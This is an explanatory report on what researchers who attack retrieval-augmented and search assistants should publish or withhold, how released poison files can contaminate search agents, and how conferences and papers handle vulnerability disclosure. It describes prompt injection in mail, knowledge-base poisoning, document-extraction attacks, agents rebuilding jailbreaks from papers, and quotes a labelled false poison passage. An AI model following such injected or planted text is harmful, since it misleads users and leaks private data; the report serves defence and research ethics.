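The comparison shows that customers needed more than the statement that Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak. That statement was accurate for the attack chain Aim reported, but a company deciding whether Copilot should read mail from strangers also needed to know that the assistant might still follow instructions in that mail. The comparison doesn't show how much harder the repairs made the attack, because Cato used AI agents to generate and test hostile prompts, and better tools may have made up for stronger defences.

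## What should be published, and what held back?

When the publication date arrives, a researcher can usually publish her idea, her measurements and any defence she has found. She should almost never publish private data she has extracted. Code and false documents are harder to decide on. Code lets other researchers check her work, but it also helps attackers who couldn't have written it. False documents carry an extra risk in RAG research because a search assistant may find the released file and repeat its claims as fact.

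### Seven things to release or withhold

Suppose the researcher has finished testing her copy of the handbook assistant and must decide what to put online with her paper.

| Item | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The idea that a false page can displace the real leave rule | Knowledge of the risk and something to test for | A direction to explore, often one already known |
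| Measured success rates | Evidence for choosing models and settings | A guide to the weakest products |
| Code that writes and plants false pages | A way to test other assistants and check the paper | A working tool |
| Attack texts, here the false pages | Identical test cases for comparing defences | Text to copy or adapt |
| The poisoned collection | An exact repeat of the experiment | Little if the handbook is invented, but a convincing fake source if it copies a real one |
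| Extracted data, such as the pay annex | Proof of the leak, which a count or a canary can also provide | The secrets themselves |
| A defence | Protection to install | A chance to design around it |

Publishing measured results usually helps defenders more than attackers. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when 13 language models were given fabricated search results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended what the attacker wanted, while Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4% of attacks. An attacker could use these figures to pick a target, but could also learn much the same by trying a few pages on each model. Without the figures, a company choosing a model would have to repeat most of the experiment.

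### How a released file can become a source

Researchers write poisoning texts to rank highly for particular questions. If they put those texts on a public page, a search assistant may retrieve them when somebody asks one of those questions, even though no attacker is involved.

Search assistants already find research files this way. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI research agent questions from six public medical test sets and let it search the web. The agent retrieved the answer along with the question for about 1% of the questions in one set and 24% in another. Its sources included dataset sites, exam-preparation pages and forums. Answers from the older sets turned up more often, probably because other sites had copied them. A new file with few links to it should therefore be less exposed.

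Those answers were correct, so the study doesn't show that a released poison file has misled anyone. But a false passage can have an effect even when it makes up a small share of the search results. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), planted text made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of what three research agents retrieved, yet the agents mentioned its claim in 30% to 53% of the cases in which it reached them.

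A public file can also enter training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies three large text collections used to train models. Deleting the original file doesn't remove any copies already in those collections.

Contamination can also make later research unreliable. If an agent finds the released file during a test, it may use the file to identify the fake pages and appear more resistant to them than it is.

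### Labels, blocked crawlers and correct answers

Labeling the documents as false may not stop chatbots from presenting their claims as true. At least one of the fake papers on bixonimania, an invented disease, stated that the whole paper was made up, according to a Nature report cited by Smithsonian magazine. Chatbots presented the disease as real despite that statement and a lead author whose name translated as "lying loser".

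A label can also get separated from the text. Suppose a file contains 500 false passages of 100 words each, with one label at the top. A system that splits the file into chunks of 512 tokens, or very roughly 390 words, will produce about 130 chunks, and only the first will contain the label. The researcher should therefore put a label in every passage. She can supply a script that removes the labels before an isolated test, so that they don't change the result.

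A researcher can also ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a file that states a website's rules for automated visitors. But *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) points out that AI web agents don't consistently obey it. An encrypted archive is safer, because a crawler that downloads it can't read the text inside. Requiring a login adds protection.

Publishing correct answers helps if they stay with the false ones. Chen and colleagues paired each of their questions with a reference answer checked against authoritative sources. If a researcher puts such answers in a separate file, a retriever may return only the false passage, so she should put the correction in that passage, along with the label.

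A reader can test offline whether the labels and corrections work by loading the released passages into their own RAG system and asking the target questions, first with the labels and corrections and then without them. If the system gives the false answers equally often both times, the precautions aren't working.

Checking whether search assistants have found the file takes longer. Before the release, the researcher asks several assistants the target questions and saves their answers. She puts a different random code in each passage, and repeats the questions for several weeks after the release. The method used by Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggests three things to look for:

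- the file's address in the search results;
- a long run of words from the file in the pages the assistant opened;
- the false answer itself, in the retrieved text or the assistant's reply.

Some services hide their searches, so the researcher can examine only the reply. The researcher also needs a comparison, such as a harmless invented fact on an unprotected page of the same site. If the assistants find that page but not the protected file, the protection is probably working. If they find neither, they may not have indexed the site yet.

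### Fabricated search results and real injections

Chen and colleagues chose 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and saved real Google results for each. A mock search interface gave the models those results, with up to three replaced by fabricated pages. The interface sent unrelated queries to live Google search, but the team never put a fabricated page on the web.

Khodayari and colleagues had a different problem, because their attack texts were already public. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from Common Crawl, for phrases typical of indirect prompt injection. After checking the matches, they had about 15,300 injection strings from 11,700 pages. Both teams divided their material into a public part and a restricted one:

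| Study | Public | On request | Not released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Code, settings, ordinary questions, attack categories, cleaned model answers, judgements of each answer, overall results | Fabricated pages, altered search results and full records of each model's run | Copyrighted search pages, working attack websites, executable code for attacks, instructions for manipulating search rankings |
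| Khodayari and colleagues | The strings, labels for their purpose and effect, and the scripts for collecting and processing them | The full dataset, including web addresses | Nothing listed |

Chen and colleagues require applicants for their restricted material to agree not to deploy it or use it to influence live search results. Anyone can recalculate the published success rates from the public judgements, but only approved applicants can check whether the fabricated pages were realistic. Even they may be unable to repeat the experiment exactly, because the team can't share the copyrighted search pages.

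Restricting access to the 264 attack files probably does more to prevent contamination of the open web than to stop attackers. GPT-5.4-mini, an inexpensive model, wrote the fabricated pages, so a competent attacker could produce similar ones. But the files include false recommendations on health and finance, and keeping them offline protects people who search for those subjects.

Khodayari and colleagues removed the website addresses to protect the sites' owners from unwanted attention. This matters because about four-fifths of the injections found in Common Crawl came from the sites' own operators, and some were meant to stop AI companies from using the sites' content. The team shared its findings with model providers and the makers of two defensive products, who could test their systems without knowing which site each injection came from. Researchers who want the addresses must apply and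 explain their purpose.

The strings give attackers little, since they were already online and 54 templates account for 95% of them. But removing the sites' addresses doesn't fully hide the sites, because the paper identifies the Common Crawl snapshot and somebody could search it for a distinctive string. That would take some effort, as the team's own collection took about four weeks on 50 parallel workers. Some strings also contain web addresses, including one printed in the paper, and researchers should replace any that identify the source before release.

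The released file could also affect an AI agent that opens it. In tests on 13 models that received the page as plain text, the models followed an injected instruction in 3.9% of trials. A researcher who publishes such a file should therefore warn users not to let an agent with access to private data or tools read it.

### What *PIDP-Attack* releases

*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined poisoning a knowledge base with adding text to the user's question. The attack succeeded 98% of the time on average in offline tests with public datasets.

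The team releases the full implementation, including the code that generates the false passages, along with settings and results for individual questions. It withholds large, ready-to-use poison collections for popular commercial platforms and any poisoned datasets aimed at real people or organisations. Verified researchers may be able to request the sensitive datasets.

This policy keeps the most immediately harmful material offline, but someone with the code could generate a similar collection for a new target. The released results may also contain false passages, if the records for individual questions include the retrieved text. The rule about real people is hard to apply to public question sets because they often ask about real people. The paper's example of a false answer names the wrong director for the film *Inception*.

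*FORGE* (2026), on poisoning AI research agents, has a stricter policy. It withholds both the scripts that build the attack and the finished documents, but explains the method and includes a defence that deployers can use. By contrast, *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI hacking agents and found that 27 withheld code or prompts but offered no other concrete countermeasure.

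### Secrecy and ready-made tools

In *MARAGE*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present an attack that makes a RAG system repeat its retrieved documents word for word. They argue that "security through obscurity", or relying on attackers' ignorance, doesn't work, and that the community is better off understanding such attacks. They promised to release all their code, scripts and datasets once a conference or journal accepted the paper.

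Keeping a new attack secret could leave defenders relying on protections that don't stop it. Telling the model not to repeat its documents cut the success rate of an older, handwritten attack to about 1%, but *MARAGE* still succeeded 79% of the time. A company that knew only about the older attack might have trusted this instruction to protect its pay annex.

This is a good reason to publish the attack's existence and success rate, but a weaker one to release a finished attack text, which someone with no technical skill could paste into an assistant. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of prompt attacks and defences, acknowledges that its prompts and code could make misuse easier, but its authors released them because they thought reproducible comparisons were worth the risk.

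*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) also favours release, arguing that defenders gain more than a sophisticated attacker does. But sophisticated attackers need the least help, and the main reason to withhold tools is to avoid helping people who want to attack but lack the skill.

The two sides disagree about how easily a competent attacker could rebuild the method from the paper. If rebuilding it takes an afternoon, withholding the code does little to stop that attacker, who might then share the tool with others, and every defender who wants to test a system has to spend an afternoon too. If it takes months of specialist work, withholding the code gives defenders useful time.

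AI agents have made it easier to rebuild attacks from published papers. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used agents to turn 30 jailbreak papers into working programs, taking an average of 28 minutes each. The programs' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points. However, for 22 of the attacks, the agents could consult code that the original authors had released.

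The agents rebuilt the other eight from the papers alone. Only two of the 30 programs fell more than ten points short of the published success rate, so at least six of those eight came within ten points of it or higher. Withholding the code for those attacks would have given little protection. Eight jailbreaks are limited evidence about RAG attacks, which may need more computation and more adjustment to the target's documents, but the agents used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

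A researcher can test whether withholding her code would help prevent misuse by giving the draft paper, without the code, to a coding agent on an isolated machine and asking it to reproduce the attack on invented documents. If the agent succeeds within an hour, withholding the code would protect very little. If it fails after several serious attempts, she has a reason to restrict the code for now. Finished attack texts and false documents about real organisations deserve more caution because attackers can use them as they are.

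### What withholding costs other researchers

Even if the code is public, other researchers may need the original false documents to reproduce a result. The reruns of *PoisonedRAG* showed that an attack's success can depend heavily on which model writes these documents. A researcher who had to regenerate withheld documents might get a lower success rate and wrongly conclude that the original result was exaggerated, or that her own defence had worked.

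Conferences therefore limit what authors can withhold. USENIX, which runs a leading security conference, required authors accepted in 2026 to share their artifacts, meaning the code, data and other materials behind a paper. Authors could ask for an exception, but if the reviewers rejected their reasons, the authors had to share the material or lose their acceptance. They also had to publish whatever wasn't sensitive. Under this rule, the handbook researcher might restrict her false pages but would still have to publish her scoring script.

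For 2027, USENIX lists "adversarial risk" as a possible reason not to publish artifacts, but asks authors to show them to reviewers if at all possible. In its 2026 *Call for Papers*, ACM CCS, another major security conference, also accepts the danger of releasing attack methods too early as a reason to withhold artifacts. It encourages authors to share partial, synthetic or redacted versions, and warns that reviewers may reject a paper if they can't evaluate a central claim.

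Confidential review lets someone outside the team check restricted material. Khodayari and colleagues gave ACM CCS reviewers their complete dataset in confidence. Both conferences ask authors to use anonymous links that don't track reviewers, but an unprotected link can spread if it appears in a public draft, so sensitive files should also have a password, which ACM CCS allows.

After publication, gated access can give other researchers the same opportunity. USENIX recommends the restricted-access feature of Zenodo, a research archive that stores files permanently and lets authors decide who may open them. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) plans to publish its code openly but give its prompts only to genuine researchers who apply. The maintainers of the four collections it draws on get 14 days to review the release before access opens. *DACE* (2026), which trains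 one model to attack another, publishes a cleaned set of attacks, shares the full set only with people who promise not to misuse it, and keeps the attacking model private.

Restricting access to files can't stop an approved applicant from leaking them, and it gives authors power over who can check their work. They might refuse a critic, or stop answering requests when they change jobs. Authors can reduce these problems by publishing their criteria for access and naming someone outside their team who can also approve requests. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the files so that later recipients can confirm they have the version used in the paper.

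## Do researchers follow these norms?

Researchers who attack language models usually take care to contain their experiments, but their papers seldom mention telling anyone who could fix the weakness. Often there was nobody obvious to tell, because the team had attacked an old model or one it had trained itself. But several teams that attacked current products from well-known companies didn't mention disclosure either. Conferences can press authors to disclose by rejecting their papers, but the leading ones have different rules, and one relaxed its rule in 2026.

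### What the conferences require

Security researchers publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers can reject a paper on ethical as well as scientific grounds. USENIX Security required an ethics section for its 2025 conference. It rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because they lacked one, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues. For 2026, every submission had to analyse its stakeholders, the people and organisations the work could affect, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* for that year allowed the organisers to reject a paper without review if it had no ethics appendix.

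For 2027, with the first submissions due on 25 August 2026, USENIX encourages but does not require the appendix. It expects established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis, and these probably include poisoning tests on a copied benchmark. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission and can ask for more information or recommend rejection.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) has the firmest rule on notification. For its May 2027 conference, authors who find a vulnerability in a deployed system must disclose it by the rebuttal deadline, when they answer reviewers' objections, though their initial submission can describe a plan instead. The chairs allow more time to disclose only in exceptional cases, and reviewers may treat a failure to disclose as a reason to reject the paper. The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) is less strict,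 asking authors who report a potentially high-impact vulnerability to have disclosed it or at least to discuss their plan to do so.

| Conference | Ethics statement | Notifying those affected | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Mandatory | Expected if the work finds a vulnerability | Mandatory, unless reviewers accept an exception |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Encouraged | No specific deadline | Mandatory, unless the authors explain why they can't share |
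| IEEE S&P 2027 | Mandatory form, with a section in accepted papers | By the rebuttal deadline | Encouraged |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Mandatory if the work raises ethical concerns | One example of how to reduce harm | Mandatory, unless the authors explain why they can't share |
| NDSS 2027 | Optional | Notice or a plan, for potentially high-impact flaws | Encouraged |

All four conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds. ACM CCS also rejects papers without review if they raise ethical concerns but lack an appendix discussing them. It says approval from a university ethics board is neither strictly necessary nor always enough.

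Many papers on attacking language models appear at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). According to the ACL Rolling Review's undated *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, authors don't have to write an ethics section, and reviewers shouldn't send a paper for full ethics review just because it lacks one. However, some ACL conferences can reject a paper without review if it has no limitations section.

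ACL authors must complete a checklist on their data, experiments and potential impacts. In June 2025, ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* that the completed checklist would appear with each accepted paper. Incorrect or misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

Mandatory ethics statements may change what authors write more than what they do. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the security research community, and several warned that too many rules could lead authors to have a language model write their ethics sections. If that happened, papers would include more ethics statements without researchers telling any more vendors about flaws.

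### How often papers mention disclosure

Three teams have counted how often published papers discuss ethics and disclosure. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) covers 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published from 2019 to 2024. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) covers every 2024 paper from the four leading security conferences. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito) covers papers on AI agents that hack, dated 2023 to 2026 and found through searches in June 2026.

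| Survey | Papers | No discussion of ethics | Report disclosing a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lent and colleagues | 80 | 41 (51%) | 0 |
| Sri Ramulu and colleagues | 1,154 | 839 (73%) | 257 (22%) |
| Happe and Cito | 54 | 17 (31%) | 1 (2%) |

The 73% figure makes security researchers look more careless than they probably are. Most of those 839 papers offered theory, proofs, system designs or detection methods, and didn't report a specific vulnerability or study people. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics. Sri Ramulu and colleagues didn't count how many papers had found a fixable flaw, so the 22% isn't a compliance rate.

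The zero in the first row is more striking, but many of the 80 papers attacked models the researchers had trained themselves, or older ones such as BERT and RoBERTa. Google and Meta still distribute those two, so the researchers could have written to them, though it's less clear what either company would have done with a report about a model released years earlier. Some of the papers also tested newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, but didn't state whether the researchers had disclosed their findings.

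Lent and colleagues could record only what authors wrote, so some authors may have notified a company without mentioning it. They also point to a 2024 paper outside their sample, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues stole part of a commercial language model. Carlini's team reported the attack to OpenAI and published after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

The survey also found that 36% of the papers had no usable code, because the link was missing or broken, or the repository was empty. Lent and colleagues regard this as a failure of public disclosure, since defenders have less time than attackers to rebuild a method. However, their count doesn't separate authors who withheld code to prevent misuse from those who never got round to posting it. They recommend that authors who withhold code explain why.

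Happe and Cito judged that disclosure didn't apply to 53 of the 54 papers they examined, because the agents had found no new vulnerability. In the remaining paper, the researchers found new flaws and reported them to the vendor.

The result looks much worse if researchers should also report ways of bypassing a model's refusals. Nine of the teams had bypassed refusals on purpose, and none mentioned telling the model's provider. Such bypasses go back to two of the field's earliest papers, so providers might have learned little from another report. Still, three other teams contacted providers about dangerous abilities they had seen in a model, so contact was possible.

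In the same survey, 91% of the papers described how the researchers had kept the agent from doing damage during tests, for example by running it in a sandbox. Only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse of the finished tool, such as restricting access to it or telling defenders how to detect it.

None of the three surveys focuses on RAG. Lent and colleagues searched for terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", which would miss many papers on poisoned knowledge bases. The best evidence on whether RAG researchers follow these norms comes from their papers.

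### What the ToxicRAG team promised

*ToxicRAG*, a September 2026 paper on an attack that plants a single false document for each question, has an unusually precise ethics statement. The team tested the attack only on its own RAG systems, filled with text from public benchmarks. It did not put poisoned documents into a public search engine, a working knowledge base, a commercial RAG product or another person's account. This rules out the main ways the false documents could have misled bystanders during the experiments.

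The team searched the documents on its own system but sent prompts to the language models through "OpenAI-compatible endpoints", which are services that accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's, whoever runs them. The team therefore doesn't claim that every model ran locally or was open source. The prompts contained benchmark text and invented claims, so there was little private information to leak. In the statement, the team doesn't mention whether the providers' terms allowed the tests.

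The false documents also attribute invented claims to real institutions and people. In the paper's worked example, a passage claims that Hugh Grant played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility* and that several film archives now agree. Greg Wise actually played the role. The team promises to label any examples it releases as synthetic attack content and to include the correct answers. It will keep them out of search indexes only "where practical". It won't publish passwords, ways to gain write access to real systems, or a tool that inserts documents into outside services.

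The team plans to notify the maintainers of affected open-source RAG components before releasing working attack code. It hadn't finished doing so when it wrote the paper, so it declines to call this completed responsible disclosure. Readers learn more from this than from a general assurance of responsible practice, because they can tell what the team has done from what it only intends to do.

The team ties the notice to the release of its code, but the paper's appendix already contains the prompts that generate the false documents. Attackers may therefore be able to use the method before the team notifies the maintainers.

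The maintainers may also find little in the notice to act on. The team promises them its findings on mitigation but left testing defences to future work. Its main test on Natural Questions used a store with 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the store was false. A maintainer could fairly object that real knowledge bases don't look like this. The team can partly answer that objection with its tests on another dataset, which used stores of up to 100,000 genuine documents. In those tests, its attack's success rate varied less with the size of the store than an older attack's did, although the team ran each test only once.

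The statement would probably satisfy NDSS, which accepts a plan. At IEEE S&P, the plan could be enough at submission, but if reviewers considered the attack a vulnerability in deployed systems, the team would have to notify the maintainers by the rebuttal deadline. The team could argue that it attacked only its own systems, but the call for papers doesn't settle whether that would exempt it from this requirement.

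### Notice, promises and silence in seven RAG papers

The term "responsible disclosure" can leave it unclear whether anyone received a report. Most of the 257 security papers that mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities used the term, and *ToxicRAG* uses it only for notification that has already happened. But Lent and colleagues count a paper in an open-access venue as public disclosure, and many authors in their field justify publishing an attack by the need to raise awareness of it. In that sense, a team could accurately claim to have disclosed a weakness even if the vendor first learned of it from the paper.

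Authors can avoid the ambiguity by stating whom they told, when they told them, and what reply they got. CtrlRAG comes close by naming OpenAI and describing its reply. The table compares that paper with six others on RAG systems or the web pages those systems retrieve.

| Paper | What the team tested | Notice reported | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicRAG | Its own systems, with some hosted models | Planned, to open-source maintainers | Makers of retrieval software |
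| CtrlRAG | Its own systems, hosted models and NVIDIA's ChatRTX | Vendors including OpenAI and DeepSeek | NVIDIA and the model companies |
| ConfusedPilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot | None in the body of the paper | Microsoft |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | Thousands of published GPTs | None in the main text | OpenAI and the builders |
| Wu and colleagues | 96 published GPTs | None in the ethics section | OpenAI and the builders |
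| Luo and colleagues | Live AI search services | The services, about malicious sites they had cited | The search services |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Injections already on the web, tried on 13 models | Model providers and the makers of two defensive products | Both groups, and the websites' owners |

These seven papers aren't a representative sample. Five concern live services or public web pages, while most researchers who attack RAG systems test only on their own machines. The table therefore can't show what share of RAG researchers notify anyone.

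Authors don't always mention notification, even when the recipient is obvious. The three papers without a statement each concern products run by a single large company, and OpenAI and Microsoft both accept vulnerability reports. The teams may still have contacted the companies privately, but readers can't tell from those parts of the papers.

Those authors also had more reason to address disclosure than the *ToxicRAG* team, because they attacked products that other people were using. If a published GPT can leak a few lines from its builder's knowledge file, the builder needs to know so they can remove the file.

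### Weak incentives or nobody to tell?

One explanation for the missing notices is that there was no suitable recipient. Lent and colleagues note that an openly available model may have no maintainer, and that retraining one to remove a weakness can be too expensive. They also note that reviewers in language research like to see an attack tested on many models. A researcher can test ten more models by buying more computing time, but she would still have to write to each model's maker and handle the replies.

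Conventional security researchers have some of the same trouble. One of the 24 whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed said that researchers sometimes can't tell which software library has the flaw, or can't find the developers responsible for it.

The other explanation is that researchers gain little from notifying anyone. Their careers depend on publications, and a report to a vendor takes time, may delay the paper, and may bring only a standard reply. In ordinary security work, people who report flaws can earn bounties and professional prestige, but RAG researchers often can't earn a bounty for the false answers and jailbreaks they study.

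Comparing the surveys doesn't show which explanation is right. Security researchers report disclosure more often than language researchers do, and they more often study products whose makers can fix them, which fits the first explanation. But three of the four security conferences already set out expectations about disclosure in their 2024 calls, while ACL conferences don't even require an ethics section, which fits the second equally well.

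The companies that found EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak all reported them to Microsoft before publishing. They knew whom to tell, and they had a commercial reason to be seen helping to fix a famous product, so either would explain why they reported first.

Papers on old and self-trained models probably don't mention disclosure mostly because there was no one to notify. That doesn't explain the papers on Copilot and published GPTs well, or the nine teams that bypassed a commercial or openly available model's refusals without mentioning a report. Weak incentives or habit seem more likely in those cases. The evidence is thin because it comes from about a dozen papers whose authors may have sent notices they didn't mention.

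A better test would compare two groups of papers from the same conference and year. In one group, the affected products would have a maintainer and a channel that accepted that kind of report. In the other, they would have neither. If the main problem is the lack of a recipient, authors in the first group should report notifying someone far more often. If both groups have low rates, weak incentives are the more likely cause. If the true rates were 50% and 20%, the study would need about 40 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also ask the authors whether they notified anyone, and ask vendors to confirm the answers where they can.

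Two changes in 2026 could provide further evidence. FLARE-AI, the reporting form launched in July, gives researchers somewhere to send reports but doesn't reward them for reporting. If more authors notify vendors once the form can reach most vendors, and conference rules stay the same, the lack of a recipient was probably holding authors back. USENIX Security also made its ethics appendix optional, which tests the other explanation because it weakens an incentive without removing any recipient. Authors who no longer have to write the appendix may leave out notices they did send, so if reported notifications fall at the 2027 conference, the study would need to find the same fall in authors' answers or vendors' records to show that incentives matter.
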